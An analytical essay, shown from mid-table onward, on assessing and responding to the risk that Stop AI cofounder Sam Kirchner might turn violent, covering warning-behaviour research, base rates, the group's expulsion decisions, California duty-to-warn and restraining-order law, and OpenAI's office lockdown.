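| Pathway | Researching, planning or preparing an attack | 68% | 19% |
| Fixation | Intense preoccupation with a person or cause | 67% | 31% |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior, or identifying with earlier attackers | 62% | 16% |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, separate from any attack plan, that tests whether the person can do it | 62% | 15% |
| Energy burst | More frequent or more varied activity connected with the target | 65% | 17% |
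| Leakage | Telling a third party about an intention to harm someone | 61% | 14% |
| Last resort | Growing desperation that seems to leave no option but violence | 61% | 19% |
| Direct threat | Threatening the target beforehand | 83% | 73% |

Meloy and colleagues used "fixation" to mean a preoccupation that keeps growing and turns angrier, usually while the person's friendships or work deteriorate, so the term doesn't describe every full-time activist. Virginia DCJS, the state's criminal justice agency, adds that a person showing last-resort behaviour comes to see the consequences of violence as justified, often after losing a partner or a job. An energy burst can look harmless to someone who sees only part of the activity. Leakage can be a boast, a hint or an unguarded remark.

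People who became violent reported an average of 5.3 of the eight behaviours, while those who did not reported about two. Direct threats hardly distinguished the two groups, partly because everyone in the study had made some kind of threat. When the researchers compared the behaviours, pathway behaviour, energy burst and novel aggression predicted violence best, each raising the odds roughly three or four times.

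These results are less solid than they look. Participants described their own past conduct in an anonymous online survey, and those who had hurt someone may have been more likely to remember feeling desperate beforehand. Most of the violence was much less serious than an attack on a company's staff. More than half of the participants became violent, so the study can't show how much danger a warning behaviour signals in a group where almost nobody becomes violent.

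The evidence on novel aggression, the behaviour closest to what Kirchner allegedly did, is also mixed. Almond and colleagues point out that only about a fifth of the terrorists in an earlier study had shown it, and that two other studies had conflicting findings on whether it made violence more or less likely.

### What people knew about lone attackers

*Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014), the most influential study of people who attack alone, examined 119 people who had carried out or planned terrorism without taking orders from a group, and found no typical profile. In about 82 per cent of cases, other people knew about the grievance behind the attack or plot, and in 79 per cent they knew about the person's extremist ideology. In 64 per cent, friends or relatives knew that the person intended to commit terrorism, and in 58 per cent somebody knew details of the preparations.

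Many of these people took part in the activities of a wider pressure group, movement or terrorist organisation, and their attacks were rarely sudden. In *Lone-actor terrorism*, a later review of the field, Gill again concluded that somebody generally knew something beforehand, although he thought sudden attacks might be becoming more common. Members of a protest group may therefore be best placed to notice that another member is planning violence.

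But they can't count on hearing about it. A 2016 study by RUSI, a British defence think tank, found leakage in only 46 per cent of European cases, even though it counted expressions of extreme views as well as of intentions. Religiously inspired attackers directed 45 per cent of their leakage to friends or family, compared with 18 per cent for right-wing attackers. So a member's silence about violence is only slightly reassuring.

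All these studies looked at known attackers and what they had said beforehand. Stop AI instead had to guess from a remark whether an attack would follow. Even if most attackers tell a friend beforehand, that doesn't mean most people who say alarming things to a friend will attack.

To solve the second problem, assessors need a *base rate*, meaning how common something is in a whole population. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) compared 125 lone-actor terrorists with 2,108 ordinary people to estimate base rates. The ordinary people were aged 18 to 50 and mostly from Britain, the United States and western Europe. Of the roughly 700 who were asked the most sensitive questions directly, nearly 13 per cent said they had expressed a desire to hurt others. About 23 per cent of the full sample of ordinary people knew somebody with an extremist ideology.

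If American adults resembled that sample, more than 30 million of them would have talked about hurting someone. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) lists only 74 extremist or grievance-based attacks and foiled plots in the country in 2025, even after a 27 per cent rise from 2024.

In the data, money trouble, bad relationships and feeling like a helpless victim were also more common among the ordinary people than among the terrorists. The real difference is probably smaller, because survey respondents can mention a bad relationship that no newspaper or court would have recorded. Even so, stress is a poor way to identify a future attacker. The terrorists more often had criminal convictions, a recent crisis or rising anger, but Clemmow and colleagues concluded that no single factor predicts violent extremism.

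### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose 1 activist in 10,000 would attack somebody. Among a million activists, 100 would attack and 999,900 would not. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

Now suppose that 80 per cent of the attackers show some warning sign, such as talking angrily about AI executives, and that 2 per cent of the other 999,900 people show it too. Almost 20,000 people who are not attackers would then show the sign, even though it is forty times as common among attackers.

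| Invented figures for a million activists | Would attack | Would not attack | Chance that one of these people would attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| People showing the single sign | 80 | 19,998 | About 0.4% |
| People showing a rare combination of signs | 50 | About 100 | About 33% |

Someone who shows the single sign has about a 1 in 250 chance of being an attacker. If *p* is the base rate, *a* the share of attackers who show the sign and *b* the share of other people who show it, the chance is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). When *p* is very small, *b* must also be very small, or harmless people who show the sign will far outnumber the attackers who do.

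The last row is for a combination of signs that 50 per cent of attackers show but only 0.01 per cent of other people do. It misses half of the attackers, more than the single sign does, but because so few harmless people show it, it raises the chance that someone who shows it is an attacker to about one in three. That is far too low to convict anyone of a crime but more than enough to justify a warning, even though two out of three warnings would concern people who were never going to attack.

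The answer depends heavily on the invented base rate. If only 1 activist in 100,000 would attack, the same combination gives about a 5 per cent chance.

Multiplying the rates of separate warning signs can also make a combination seem rarer among harmless people than it is. If 2 per cent of harmless people show each of three signs, multiplying gives 0.0008 per cent for all three, but this assumes that the signs are unrelated. Almond and colleagues found that most of the warning behaviours tended to occur together in nonviolent people too. Somebody under great strain may be preoccupied, desperate and short-tempered at once without being dangerous.

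The formula also shows why ardent belief justifies little suspicion inside a group like Stop AI. If every member thinks AI is about to kill everyone, then *a* and *b* are both 100 per cent, and knowing that a particular member believes it leaves the chance unchanged. The belief could still help explain why someone attacked, but members can't use it to tell which of them might attack.

City Journal made this mistake when it listed the warning signs that Kirchner's case supposedly revealed. It described a "disaffected young person" who is consumed by abstract risks, convinced of his own righteousness, and part of a community that keeps raising the moral stakes. None of these signs is an action. They would fit many student activists, and the magazine admitted that they weren't unique to the campaign against AI.

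Assessors can also underestimate a danger, even after repeated warnings. In July 2024 a young man killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, England. According to *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs*, he had a history of violence, and people had referred him three times to government programmes meant to prevent extremism. They had noticed his conduct as well as his opinions. Ebbrecht describes the difficulty as separating signal from noise. Most angry talk and dark humour is noise, but it deserves more attention when it becomes more frequent or intense, or comes with other signs such as isolation or a crisis.

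### Kirchner's conduct in order

Kirchner's friends noticed his intensity well before November. They told Tiffany that he was sometimes hot-headed and dogmatic, and that he suffered under the strain of his beliefs. Kaufmyn said he had "the weight of the world on his shoulders". Sorgen, who had urged him to tone things down, recognised the feeling. As a young woman she had protested against nuclear weapons and fallen into a deep depression when people were indifferent. Her history shows that such intensity is a poor sign of danger, though it gave Kirchner's friends good reason to worry about his health, as they did.

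Kirchner's **fear for his sister** was also visible. Ebbrecht notes that lone attackers often combine a personal grievance with a political one, and Kirchner blamed OpenAI for endangering people he loved. An assessor would have recorded this as a possible motive, but anyone who has a family and expects extinction has the same motive.

His **willingness to die** was a weaker sign of danger than it now sounds, even if it seems the most ominous of the early signs in hindsight. He declared it more than a year before he disappeared, then spent the following months sitting in doorways and waiting for the police. By the autumn of 2025 it was part of how he normally talked. It would have meant much more if he had first said it in November, just after losing an argument about the group's direction.

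Until 16 November, then, an assessor would have had a frightened and committed man who had repeatedly broken the law in peaceful ways.

The quarrel over wording was not very alarming in itself, since activists often argue about slogans and walk out of meetings. It was more serious because Kirchner had recently lost much of his influence over a group he had helped to found. Such a loss can come before last-resort behaviour, though most people who lose an internal election just sulk or leave.

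The alleged assault that evening was the first clear change. If Hall's account is right, Kirchner had moved from words to violence, and no friend has publicly described him hitting anyone before. The assault fits Meloy's definition of novel aggression only loosely, because several punches during an argument over money look more like a loss of temper than a test of whether he could hurt someone, and the alleged victim was a fellow campaigner. It was strong evidence that Kirchner might be dangerous to people who crossed him, but weaker evidence that he might travel to an office and attack strangers.

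The remark about nonviolence made the second possibility harder to dismiss. It was closer to last-resort thinking than to leakage in the strict sense, because he did not say that he intended to harm anyone. Last-resort thinking combines the belief that peaceful methods are failing with the belief that violence is the only option left. He had apparently reached the first belief, but nobody has reported him expressing the second. The obvious next step was to ask him what he meant and what he planned to do instead, and it is unclear whether anyone did.

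The anonymous callers' claims would completely change this reading. If Kirchner did threaten to buy weapons and kill people at OpenAI, that was clearly leakage, and any attempt to get the weapons would have been pathway behaviour. Without those claims, there is no public evidence that he researched a target or prepared an attack, and such preparation was among the best predictors in the study by Almond and colleagues.

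Kirchner's apology, his agreement to admit publicly what he had done, and his continued contact with the group until Thursday all counted in his favour. Ebbrecht says that assessments should take account of such protective factors, including a person's ties to other people, although researchers have studied them much less than risk factors. But Kirchner reportedly apologised and gave up on nonviolence in the same conversation. A man can be sincerely sorry for hitting a friend and still think force is justified against somebody he regards as a murderer.

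Kirchner's disappearance on Friday was a sharp change in conduct, because he had wanted a trial for a year and was due to speak outside the court that morning. An assessor would have learned much less from the phone and laptop he left behind, because he could have had harmless reasons for leaving them.

His absence mattered most because it made the reassuring evidence out of date. On Thursday members could still talk to him and judge his mood. By Friday they knew of an alleged assault, a demand for money, a reported loss of faith in nonviolence and a missed court hearing, and couldn't ask him about any of it. Very few campaigners who fear AI would have done all these things in six days. The group was right to treat the combination as a reason to warn people, even though no attack followed.

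The reports of the alleged assault, the demand for money and the remark about nonviolence came mainly from Hall. They are weaker evidence than reports from three separate witnesses would be, because if Hall had misunderstood or exaggerated, all three could be wrong. In an emergency, this is a reason to ask more questions but not to delay warning people.

### Hindsight and Ellen's regret

After an alarm like this, people search a person's past for warning signs and nearly always find some. Researchers have the same problem. In *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, Amman, Kupper and Meloy (2026) found that the man who murdered 11 people in a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018 had shown 72 per cent of the TRAP-18's indicators. Their study helps show what the indicators look like in a real case, but the researchers already knew what he had done when they examined his history. Nobody knows how many people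 with similar histories never attacked anyone. Clemmow and colleagues cite a review that found 50 empirical articles on the causes of violent extremism, only six of which used a control group.

Almond and colleagues want researchers to follow people from the moment they make a threat and record what they do before anyone knows the outcome. A small group can do something similar by writing down worrying remarks word for word, with the date. Stop AI's members could then have checked whether Kirchner had become more desperate during the autumn or only seemed to have in hindsight.

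After the disappearance, Ellen wrote of feeling responsible for "not having picked up on the possibility that Sam could act out". Ellen had seen friction over how the group coordinated and, along with the organisers on the ground, had pushed back on some matters, but had not expected anything like this.

The regret is understandable, but it is hard to see what warning sign Ellen should have noticed before 16 November. No friend has publicly said that Kirchner talked about hurting anyone before that date. Ellen could have recognised that Kirchner was under strain and needed help, which would have been worth acting on even if he had never become dangerous.

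## Expelling a member and deciding whom to warn

Stop AI's members had to respond to the alleged assault while their leader was recovering from it and a court hearing was five days away. They had no known procedure for handling a violent member, so they probably decided each step as it came up. Most of their choices look sensible, though some were riskier than they may have seemed that week.

### Sunday night and Monday

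Kaufmyn was right to go to the hospital with Hall. Symptoms of concussion can appear hours after a blow, and a medical record made the same evening is useful whatever the injured person later decides. The members could also have called the police that night. Hall may not have wanted a friend arrested just before a hearing, and people who get arrested at protests don't always expect the police to help. Reporting a punch is mostly the victim's decision, but without a complaint the police would have had little to investigate.

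Nobody has said publicly whether Hall reported the assault to the police. In a statement quoted by Techdirt, Stop AI said only that it told police about "the potential danger to AI developers". California has long required hospital staff to report assault injuries to the local police, so officers may have heard about the assault anyway.

Meeting Kirchner was a bigger risk, and the group could have refused to see him until it had outside advice. By talking to him, members learned that he accepted responsibility, and Hall heard the remark about nonviolence, the most important warning they got all week. But Hall, as the alleged victim, should not have had to be there. It is hard for anyone in such a small group to step aside, but another member or a trusted outsider could have talked to him instead.

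Kirchner also agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. A public statement would have let other activists know about the assault and given him a way to start putting things right. But he was already a defendant in a criminal case, and a public confession to hitting someone could have become evidence in another, so he needed to speak to his lawyer before promising one. A written apology to Hall and the members would have been a gentler first step for a man who, by his friends' account, was under great strain. His post on X early on Friday didn't mention the assault, and it is unclear whether the group had given him a deadline.

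The call to the San Francisco police on Monday deserves more credit than it usually gets. Members reported a friend and cofounder within about a day, over a vague remark. Nothing came of the call, which isn't very surprising, because saying that nonviolence has stopped working is not a crime. In California, a criminal threat has to be a threat to kill or seriously injure someone, and it has to be specific enough to put that person in lasting fear.

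After that call, the members could also have contacted the police in Oakland, where Kirchner lived, or the FBI, which takes reports of possible attacks. They could have sent a written account with Kirchner's exact words, asked for a reference number, and called again on Tuesday. There is no public sign that anyone followed up before Friday.

### Three days of private handling

From Tuesday to Thursday, the police were the only outsiders the group had told. Given what members knew then, they were right not to tell the public. Kirchner was still in touch, had apologised, and had not named a target. Announcing that he might be dangerous would have humiliated him and probably ended any chance of talking to him.

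Whether members should have told OpenAI is harder to judge. By Monday they knew about the alleged assault and the remark about nonviolence, the two most worrying facts of the week. They also knew that Kirchner was angriest with OpenAI, since he had helped to blockade it. A short call to its security team would have taken very little effort.

But a confidential call on Tuesday might not have stayed private. OpenAI's internal warning on Friday reached a reporter within hours, and WIRED published it. If the call had leaked too, Kirchner would have learned from the news that his friends had reported him to the company he was about to face in court.

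The group also had reasons to hope the problem would stay small. It had invited reporters to hear Kirchner speak on Friday morning, and the campaign was going unusually well. "We were making progress," Hall said later in SFGATE's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*, which also reported that members blamed Kirchner's absence from court for the loss of the Altman subpoena. Nothing suggests that they kept quiet to protect the trial, but they had so much to lose that they were poorly placed to judge how serious the problem was.

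Research on bystanders gives some reason for concern. In *Prior Knowledge of Potential School-Based Violence* (2008), William Pollack and colleagues interviewed 15 young people who had known something about a planned school attack. Many had misjudged how likely or imminent the attack was. Stop AI's members similarly wrote that they had not considered Kirchner an immediate threat. But friends of people who never attack anyone also say they see no immediate threat, and researchers don't interview those friends afterwards.

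Friends also tend to hesitate for decent reasons. In *The Critical Role of Friends in Networks for Countering Violent Extremism* (2016), Michael Williams, John Horgan and William Evans found that friends may be the best placed to notice a problem but are reluctant to report it for fear of damaging the friendship. For *Community Reporting Thresholds* (2017), Paul Thomas and colleagues asked people in Britain what they would do if someone close to them became involved in violent extremism. Most said they would talk to the person first, then turn to family or others they trusted, and go to the police last. They also wanted to hear what had happened to their report. The situations were hypothetical, so the answers can't show what these people would really do. Compared with the order they described, though, Stop AI went to the police remarkably early, and its call led to nothing, which is the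 kind of response that discourages people from calling again.

It was reasonable for the group to keep the matter private at first, but it should have used that time better. On Monday, members could have chosen one person to speak to Kirchner every day and agreed on what would make them warn OpenAI at once, such as a missed call, talk of a weapon or a visit to the company's offices. Someone could have offered to travel to court with him on Friday. They could have done all this without deciding whether he was dangerous. The group might then have raised the alarm several hours earlier, because Kirchner announced online, well before he missed his hearing, that he had left the group.

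### What expulsion does

Stop AI had strong reasons to expel Kirchner. He had allegedly punched Hall in the head, so Hall could not reasonably be expected to attend meetings with him, and other members had a right to feel safe. The group's rule of nonviolence would also have lost credibility if the group had kept a founder who had allegedly broken it and reportedly no longer believed in it.

Expulsion doesn't make the person less dangerous to anyone else, however. *Enhancing School Safety Using a Threat Assessment Model* (2018), a US Secret Service guide for schools, warns that removing a student does not remove the risk, that former students have carried out several attacks, and that an expelled student may lose contact with adults and friends who were a good influence. Kirchner's case was worse in one respect, because the group was apparently his work and much of his social life as well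 as his cause. Some of its members had been his housemates.

Experiments show that rejection can make people more aggressive, at least for a short time. In *If You Can't Join Them, Beat Them* (2001), Jean Twenge and colleagues told some students that they would end up alone in life, or that the other participants had rejected them. These students later blasted another person with louder noise than other students did, even when that person had done nothing to them. They were no more aggressive than other students towards someone who had praised them, which suggests that a little kindness may help.

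*Exploring a Pathway to Radicalization* (2020), a more political study by Emma Renström, Hanna Bäck and Holly Knapton, found that excluded people who were especially sensitive to rejection moved towards the views of a radical group that accepted them. Nobody has reported that Kirchner had such a group to go to.

A noise blast in a laboratory is very different from an attack on an office. Studies of real attackers are more dramatic but harder to interpret. In *Teasing, Rejection, and Violence*, Mark Leary and colleagues (2003) studied 15 American school shootings and found bullying, ostracism or romantic rejection in all but two. But most teenagers have been through at least one of these, and the study had no comparison group of rejected teenagers who hurt nobody.

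Research on how people leave violent groups gives mixed support for keeping the friendship going. In *Why They Leave*, Mary Beth Altier and colleagues (2017) analysed 87 autobiographical accounts by former members of terrorist groups. The writers more often attributed leaving to problems with the group, such as a failing strategy, quarrels with leaders or exhaustion, than to the attraction of a family or an ordinary job. A caring friend may therefore be less able to draw someone away from violence than people like to think. Kirchner had similar complaints, but the strategy he had lost faith in was peaceful.

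No study appears to have compared expelled members with similar people whose groups kept them, which is the comparison needed to find out whether expulsion makes violence more likely. The existing research gives a group reason to be careful about how it expels someone, but it is far too weak to justify keeping a violent member.

Kirchner's history doesn't settle the matter either. Elmore told Goldman that she had already thrown him out of PauseAI in 2024, and he spent the next year protesting peacefully. We can't interpret his behavior after the second expulsion without knowing when it happened. He stayed in contact with members for days afterwards if they told him on Monday, but vanished within hours if they told him on Thursday evening.

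A group can end someone's membership without ending every relationship with him. It should take away his keys, passwords and access to money on the same day. This was especially important for Stop AI because SFGATE reported a dispute over control of the group's social media as well as its funds. One member he trusts, other than the person he allegedly hurt, can then stay in touch and make sure he has somewhere to sleep and someone to talk to. Some contact can survive a removal. Stop AI says it removed Reichstadter in 2025, yet Gazetteer SF found him speaking beside Kaufmyn at the group's press conference in 2026 and described him as currently affiliated with it.

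People disagree about whether Kirchner should ever be allowed back. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of WIRED's report wrote that his time working on AI issues "in any capacity has to be over". Kaufmyn has spoken of going forward "in unity" with him. The commenter is right that Kirchner shouldn't organise protests again, and Hall shouldn't have to work with him. But a man who believes everyone is about to die loses his main peaceful outlet if he is told he may never again do anything about it. Kirchner could still write to politicians or study the subject on his own, and it would have been worth telling him so when expelling him.

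### What California law asks of friends

Most private people in California have no legal duty to warn anyone that another person may become violent. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the state's Supreme Court restated the general rule that people who have not created a danger usually have no duty to protect others from it, unless they have a special relationship with the victim or with the person who might do harm. Parents, for example, have such a relationship with their young children. A court would probably not find one between a loose group of volunteers and an adult they had just expelled, though it might. Someone who promises to pass on a warning may also have a duty to do so if other people are relying on that promise.

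Psychotherapists are the famous exception. In 1969 a Berkeley student, Prosenjit Poddar, told a psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. California law now limits liability to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police.

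Even a therapist might have had no duty to report what Hall says he heard on Monday, because the remark contained no threat and identified no victim. The claim that Kirchner wanted to murder people at OpenAI would have come much closer to meeting the legal test. The Tarasoff case doesn't bind friends, but it shows why somebody may need to warn the person in danger directly, since a call to the police that leads to nothing doesn't protect that person.

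Someone who reports a danger to the police in good faith generally won't lose a defamation case over a mistake, but the law doesn't protect a report the caller knows is false or makes with reckless disregard for the truth. Knowingly making a false report of a crime is also a crime. Warnings to a company have somewhat weaker protection, which is another reason to repeat only what one has seen or heard.

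### Gun orders and crisis services

California has had *gun violence restraining orders* since 2016. A judge can use one to stop a person from having or buying guns and ammunition, even if that person has committed no crime. Police officers, close relatives, employers, partners, and some colleagues and teachers can ask for an order. So can anyone who lives with the person or did within the past six months.

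That last rule might have helped Stop AI, whose core members had shared a house. If any of them had lived with Kirchner since mid-May, that person could have applied without waiting for the police, though a friend who had never lived with him could not have.

A judge can issue a temporary order without the person present, and it lasts up to 21 days, until a hearing. The judge must find a substantial likelihood that the person will soon hurt somebody with a gun, and that milder measures would not be enough. After the hearing, an order can last one to five years but requires stronger evidence. Hall could have offered his hospital form and his account of a recent assault, the kind of evidence judges must consider. The remark about nonviolence would have helped less, since it was vague and only he had heard it. A judge could reasonably have granted or refused an order.

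An order would have barred Kirchner from legally buying a gun in California. It might not have added much in the short run, because the state already makes buyers wait ten days. If he had started a purchase on Monday 17 November, he would not have had the gun by that Friday. An order also does not stop someone from buying a weapon illegally, or from making a petrol bomb, as the man accused of attacking Altman's home allegedly did in April 2026. Kirchner might also have taken the court papers as proof that his friends had turned on him.

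There is some encouraging evidence for these orders. In *Extreme Risk Protection Orders Intended to Prevent Mass Shootings* (2019), Garen Wintemute and colleagues examined 21 California cases in which people had apparently threatened mass shootings. None of the threatened shootings took place after the orders, though Wintemute and colleagues noted that nobody can know how many would have happened without them.

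Crisis services could have helped without anyone having to prove that Kirchner was dangerous. The national 988 line takes calls from people worried about a friend, and a counsellor can help them decide what to say. Oakland's fire department also has a team that can respond to some people in distress instead of the police. Teams like this usually can't handle a violent person or a possible weapon, so it would have been most useful before the assault, when Kirchner's friends could see the strain he was under.

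Police and authorised clinicians can hold someone for up to 72 hours if a mental disorder makes that person a danger to themselves or others, or unable to meet basic needs. Friends can describe what they have seen, but they can't order a hold. Fearing AI isn't a mental disorder, and it isn't publicly known whether Kirchner would have met the criteria for a hold.

### The warnings on Friday

When Kirchner missed his hearing, members went to his flat. Asking the police to check on him would have been safer for them if he had been violent. But sending armed officers to a frightened man's door has its own dangers, and friends could get there quickly. It would have been wise to go in pairs and tell somebody else where they were going. Once they found the flat empty, they had good reason to leave everything as it was and call the police. California police must accept a missing person report without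 a waiting period, but it is unclear whether anyone filed one that day.

Members contacted the police and several companies. At least one AI safety advocate has since written about personally phoning company security teams. Several callers are more likely to get someone to listen, but they can also make weak information look strong. A security team that hears the same story from three people may think it has three witnesses when all of them are repeating Hall. Each caller should say where the information came from.

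The people a group might warn can do quite different things with the information.

| Whom to warn | What they could do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Search for him, check on him, seek a gun order | Officers may treat him mainly as a suspect |
| Company security | Watch the entrances and warn staff | The warning may spread well beyond the company |
| His family | Suggest where he has gone, call him, seek a gun order | A frightened relative may search alone |
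| A crisis line | Advise his friends and talk to him if he calls | It has little power to find him |
| The public | Report a sighting | Strangers may confront him, and his name stays online |

Once the group no longer knew where Kirchner was, waiting another day to be more certain could have left OpenAI's staff at risk. A warning to the police or a company should give his exact words, who heard them and when, and when someone last spoke to him. It should also include the reassuring facts, which here were that the group did not believe he had a weapon and that he had apologised for the assault. Leaving those out might get a faster response, but it could also endanger him.

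### The cost of being wrong

Most people who prompt a warning like this were never going to attack anyone, but they can lose their job, reputation or friends because of it. An unconfirmed claim that Kirchner might have bought weapons went out over police radio on Friday, and City Journal later called him "an actual would-be assassin, perhaps armed".

Telling the police that someone may have a gun can affect whether they shoot him. In *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2020), Paul Taylor put officers through a simulated call in which a man pulled out a mobile phone. Of the officers whose dispatcher had said he seemed to be holding a gun, 62 per cent shot him, compared with 28 per cent of those who were told nothing about what he was holding. The results may not carry over fully to real calls, and officers do need to know about real weapons. But an unconfirmed guess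 about a gun could get an unarmed man killed, especially if he is exhausted or frightened and slow to follow orders.

The warnings may also have made it harder for Kirchner to come home. If he went camping because he was ashamed of hitting a friend, he could at first have returned to an apology and an awkward conversation. Within two weeks, he would also have faced arrest for missing court and news reports about his supposed plan to murder people. Hall spent two and a half weeks searching the Bay Area's hills and alleys for him, worried that he might hurt somebody else or himself.

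The group still had reason to raise the alarm on Friday, when staying silent could have led to somebody's death. But the people who raised it could also help to correct it. The group told the public that it knew of no specific threat, and police were still warning about a possibly armed man ten days later. If members thought the warning went beyond what they knew, they should have asked the police to change it and to send somebody Kirchner trusted if officers found him.

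## Protecting the people threatened: the OpenAI lockdown

On 21 November, OpenAI's security staff knew much less about Kirchner than his friends did, but they controlled the buildings where the people at risk worked, so they could protect those people without first deciding whether he was dangerous.

### The measures

Most of what the public knows about the lockdown comes from Slack messages that WIRED quoted. OpenAI named Kirchner, posted three photographs of him, and told San Francisco employees to stay inside. A senior member of the security team, who saw no sign of an active threat, later described the steps as "measured precautions". The company also told employees to take off their badges when leaving the building and to avoid wearing clothes with its logo.

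The advice about badges and clothes was sensible and easy to follow. A lanyard or company hoodie would have made it easy for an attacker who didn't know any employees by sight to identify them on the street. Staying inside helps against a gunman in the street, but it could be the wrong response to a fire, which the man accused of the April 2026 attack allegedly planned to set at OpenAI's headquarters.

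Police received the disputed 911 call just before 11 am, but according to WIRED, it was afternoon when OpenAI told staff to stay inside. If both times are right, about an hour or more passed between the call and the instruction. OpenAI may have spent that time checking the caller's report, or may not have heard about it straight away.

OpenAI gave WIRED no statement before the article appeared. It is not publicly known when the lockdown ended, how many people it affected, or whether OpenAI told staff afterwards that the danger had passed. The Slack alert began with "Our information indicates", which does not identify the source. OpenAI could have been relying on Stop AI's warning, on the police, or on both. If the police were only repeating what Stop AI's members had told them, they did not independently confirm the warning.

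### Acting on an unconfirmed threat

A company that waits for proof of an attack will usually get it too late. Whether to lock down depends on how likely the threat is to be real, and on how much harm would come from locking down needlessly or from staying open during an attack. If *p* is the chance of an attack that day, *H* the harm it would do, *r* the share of that harm a lockdown would prevent, and *C* the harm caused by the lockdown itself, locking down makes sense when *p* × *r* × *H* is greater than *C*.

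A lockdown can be justified even when an attack is unlikely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lockdown wastes one hour for each of 1,000 people, and that an attack would kill one person who could expect to live another 40 years, or about 350,000 hours. If staying inside would halve the chance of that death, the lockdown is worth it whenever the chance of an attack is above 1 in 175. Measuring a life in office hours is crude, but no reasonable change to the numbers would require OpenAI to be sure of an attack. It only needed a threat that it couldn't dismiss, and it was hard to dismiss one involving a named man who had blockaded its offices and whose own friends were worried about him.

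This calculation omits the harm to Kirchner, which was potentially serious. The result also changes if threats arrive every week, because people may ignore the next one after repeated false alarms.

A few months earlier, OpenAI had made a different choice about a threat to other people. According to Mother Jones (2026), OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police about a ChatGPT user, but company leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk, and OpenAI only banned the account. Eight months later, in February 2026, the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people, including five children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Local police already knew about other worrying behaviour, so a report from OpenAI might not have prevented the killings.

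The shooting happened after the lockdown, so it can't explain OpenAI's caution in November. But the company apparently acted on weaker evidence when its own staff were at risk. The difference is partly defensible because a lockdown mostly inconveniences the people it protects, while a report to the police can send armed officers to a harmless person's door. The families in Tumbler Ridge could still fairly ask why OpenAI required stronger evidence before acting to protect their children.

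### What California requires of employers

Since July 2024, section 6401.9 of California's Labor Code has required most employers in the state to have a written plan for preventing workplace violence. The law's definition of a threat includes online posts and conduct that people perceive as showing an intention to cause physical harm, so an employer can't ignore a remark just because it is vague. The table compares some of the main requirements with what OpenAI did.

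| What the plan must cover | OpenAI's known response |
|---|---|
| Telling staff about an emergency, including its nature and location | Slack messages with a name, photographs and instructions |
| Evacuation or shelter | Staff stayed inside |
| Getting help from security staff or the police | The security team took part; OpenAI has not said whether it called the police |
| Assessing a newly discovered hazard | An assessment was under way that day; its result is not public |
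| Investigating and recording violent incidents | Not public |

The visible measures fit the law well. It is less clear whether OpenAI had to meet the last requirement by recording the threat in its log of violent incidents, because the law defines workplace violence as occurring in a place of employment, and Kirchner allegedly made his threat somewhere else. If OpenAI did record it, employees could ask for a copy of the log, which the company would have to provide within 15 days. The log must leave out anything that would identify the people involved, whereas the alert contained a name and three photographs.

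California also lets an employer ask a court to keep a dangerous person away from its staff. WomensLaw's *Harassment, unlawful violence, or credible threat of violence at workplace* (2025) reproduces the statute, section 527.8 of the Code of Civil Procedure. The statute defines a credible threat as a deliberate statement or course of conduct that would make a reasonable person fear for their own or their family's safety and that "serves no legitimate purpose". The judge normally has to rule on the request the same day. A temporary order lasts up to 21 days, or 25 if the court delays the hearing, and bans the person from having or buying guns. After the hearing, the judge can issue an order lasting up to three years, but only on "clear and convincing evidence".

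OpenAI would have had a reasonable case for a temporary order if it could produce someone who had heard Kirchner threaten to murder its staff. Without such a witness, its case would have been weak. The alleged assault on Hall would not have been enough by itself, because Hall did not work for OpenAI, and the remark about nonviolence didn't mention anyone. HCAMag's *California Court of Appeal reverses workplace violence restraining order* describes a case in which a credit union obtained an order against a member to protect an employee, but the appeal court overturned it because the evidence didn't show a credible threat.

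An employer must also have the papers delivered to the person, normally at least five days before the hearing. According to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, this usually isn't difficult even with people who are hard to locate, but it would have been with Kirchner, since neither his friends nor the police could find him. An order could still have been useful if he had turned up at the office, because the statute counts it as delivered if an officer who comes across the person explains it aloud.

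None of the main accounts of the lockdown mentions a restraining order against Kirchner. It is unclear whether OpenAI asked for one, but San Francisco's court records could settle this. News coverage did report an order for Reichstadter to stay away from OpenAI, which he allegedly broke. Court orders are less effective against people who are willing to go to jail, and Stop AI's founders had built their campaign around being jailed.

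### Names, photographs and leaks

Guards and receptionists needed Kirchner's photograph, but it is less obvious that every employee did. Someone walking to a train might have recognised him and turned back, but frightened people also easily mistake a stranger of about the right age and build for a wanted man. OpenAI could have given the photographs only to guards and receptionists and told everyone else what to do, though staff who later learned that the company had withheld them would have had good reason to be angry.

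A company that sends a name to a large workforce can't expect it to stay internal. WIRED left Kirchner's name out when it published the leaked messages, but anyone who played the police radio recording archived on Citizen could already hear it, and Stop AI named him the next day. OpenAI's alert therefore probably didn't make him publicly known, but it did give many people his face and the most alarming version of the story.

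The alert, like Stop AI's own warnings, needed to include the source of its information and what was unconfirmed. Staff could also have been told when to expect an update and that Kirchner had left Stop AI. Instead, the alert described him as "from StopAI", which could make an employee wary of anyone holding one of the group's red flyers.

The suspicion also spread to people with no connection to him. PauseAI US felt it had to explain in public that its volunteers obeyed the law. Lubrano, the extremism researcher, told Goldman after the April attack that it was "easy to conflate all of these groups". Police can make the same mistake if they rely on evidence as weak as a meme. Gizmodo's *Philly Cops Are Reportedly Monitoring Anti-AI Memes, According to Internal Alert* describes a bulletin from a regional fusion centre, where police and other agencies share intelligence. The bulletin tracked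 hostility to AI on social media and warned of destructive action offline.

The workplace violence statute handles this better because it doesn't let a judge ban constitutionally protected speech or other activity, so an employer can't use it to remove peaceful pickets. A company's own security team has no such limit on whom it watches.

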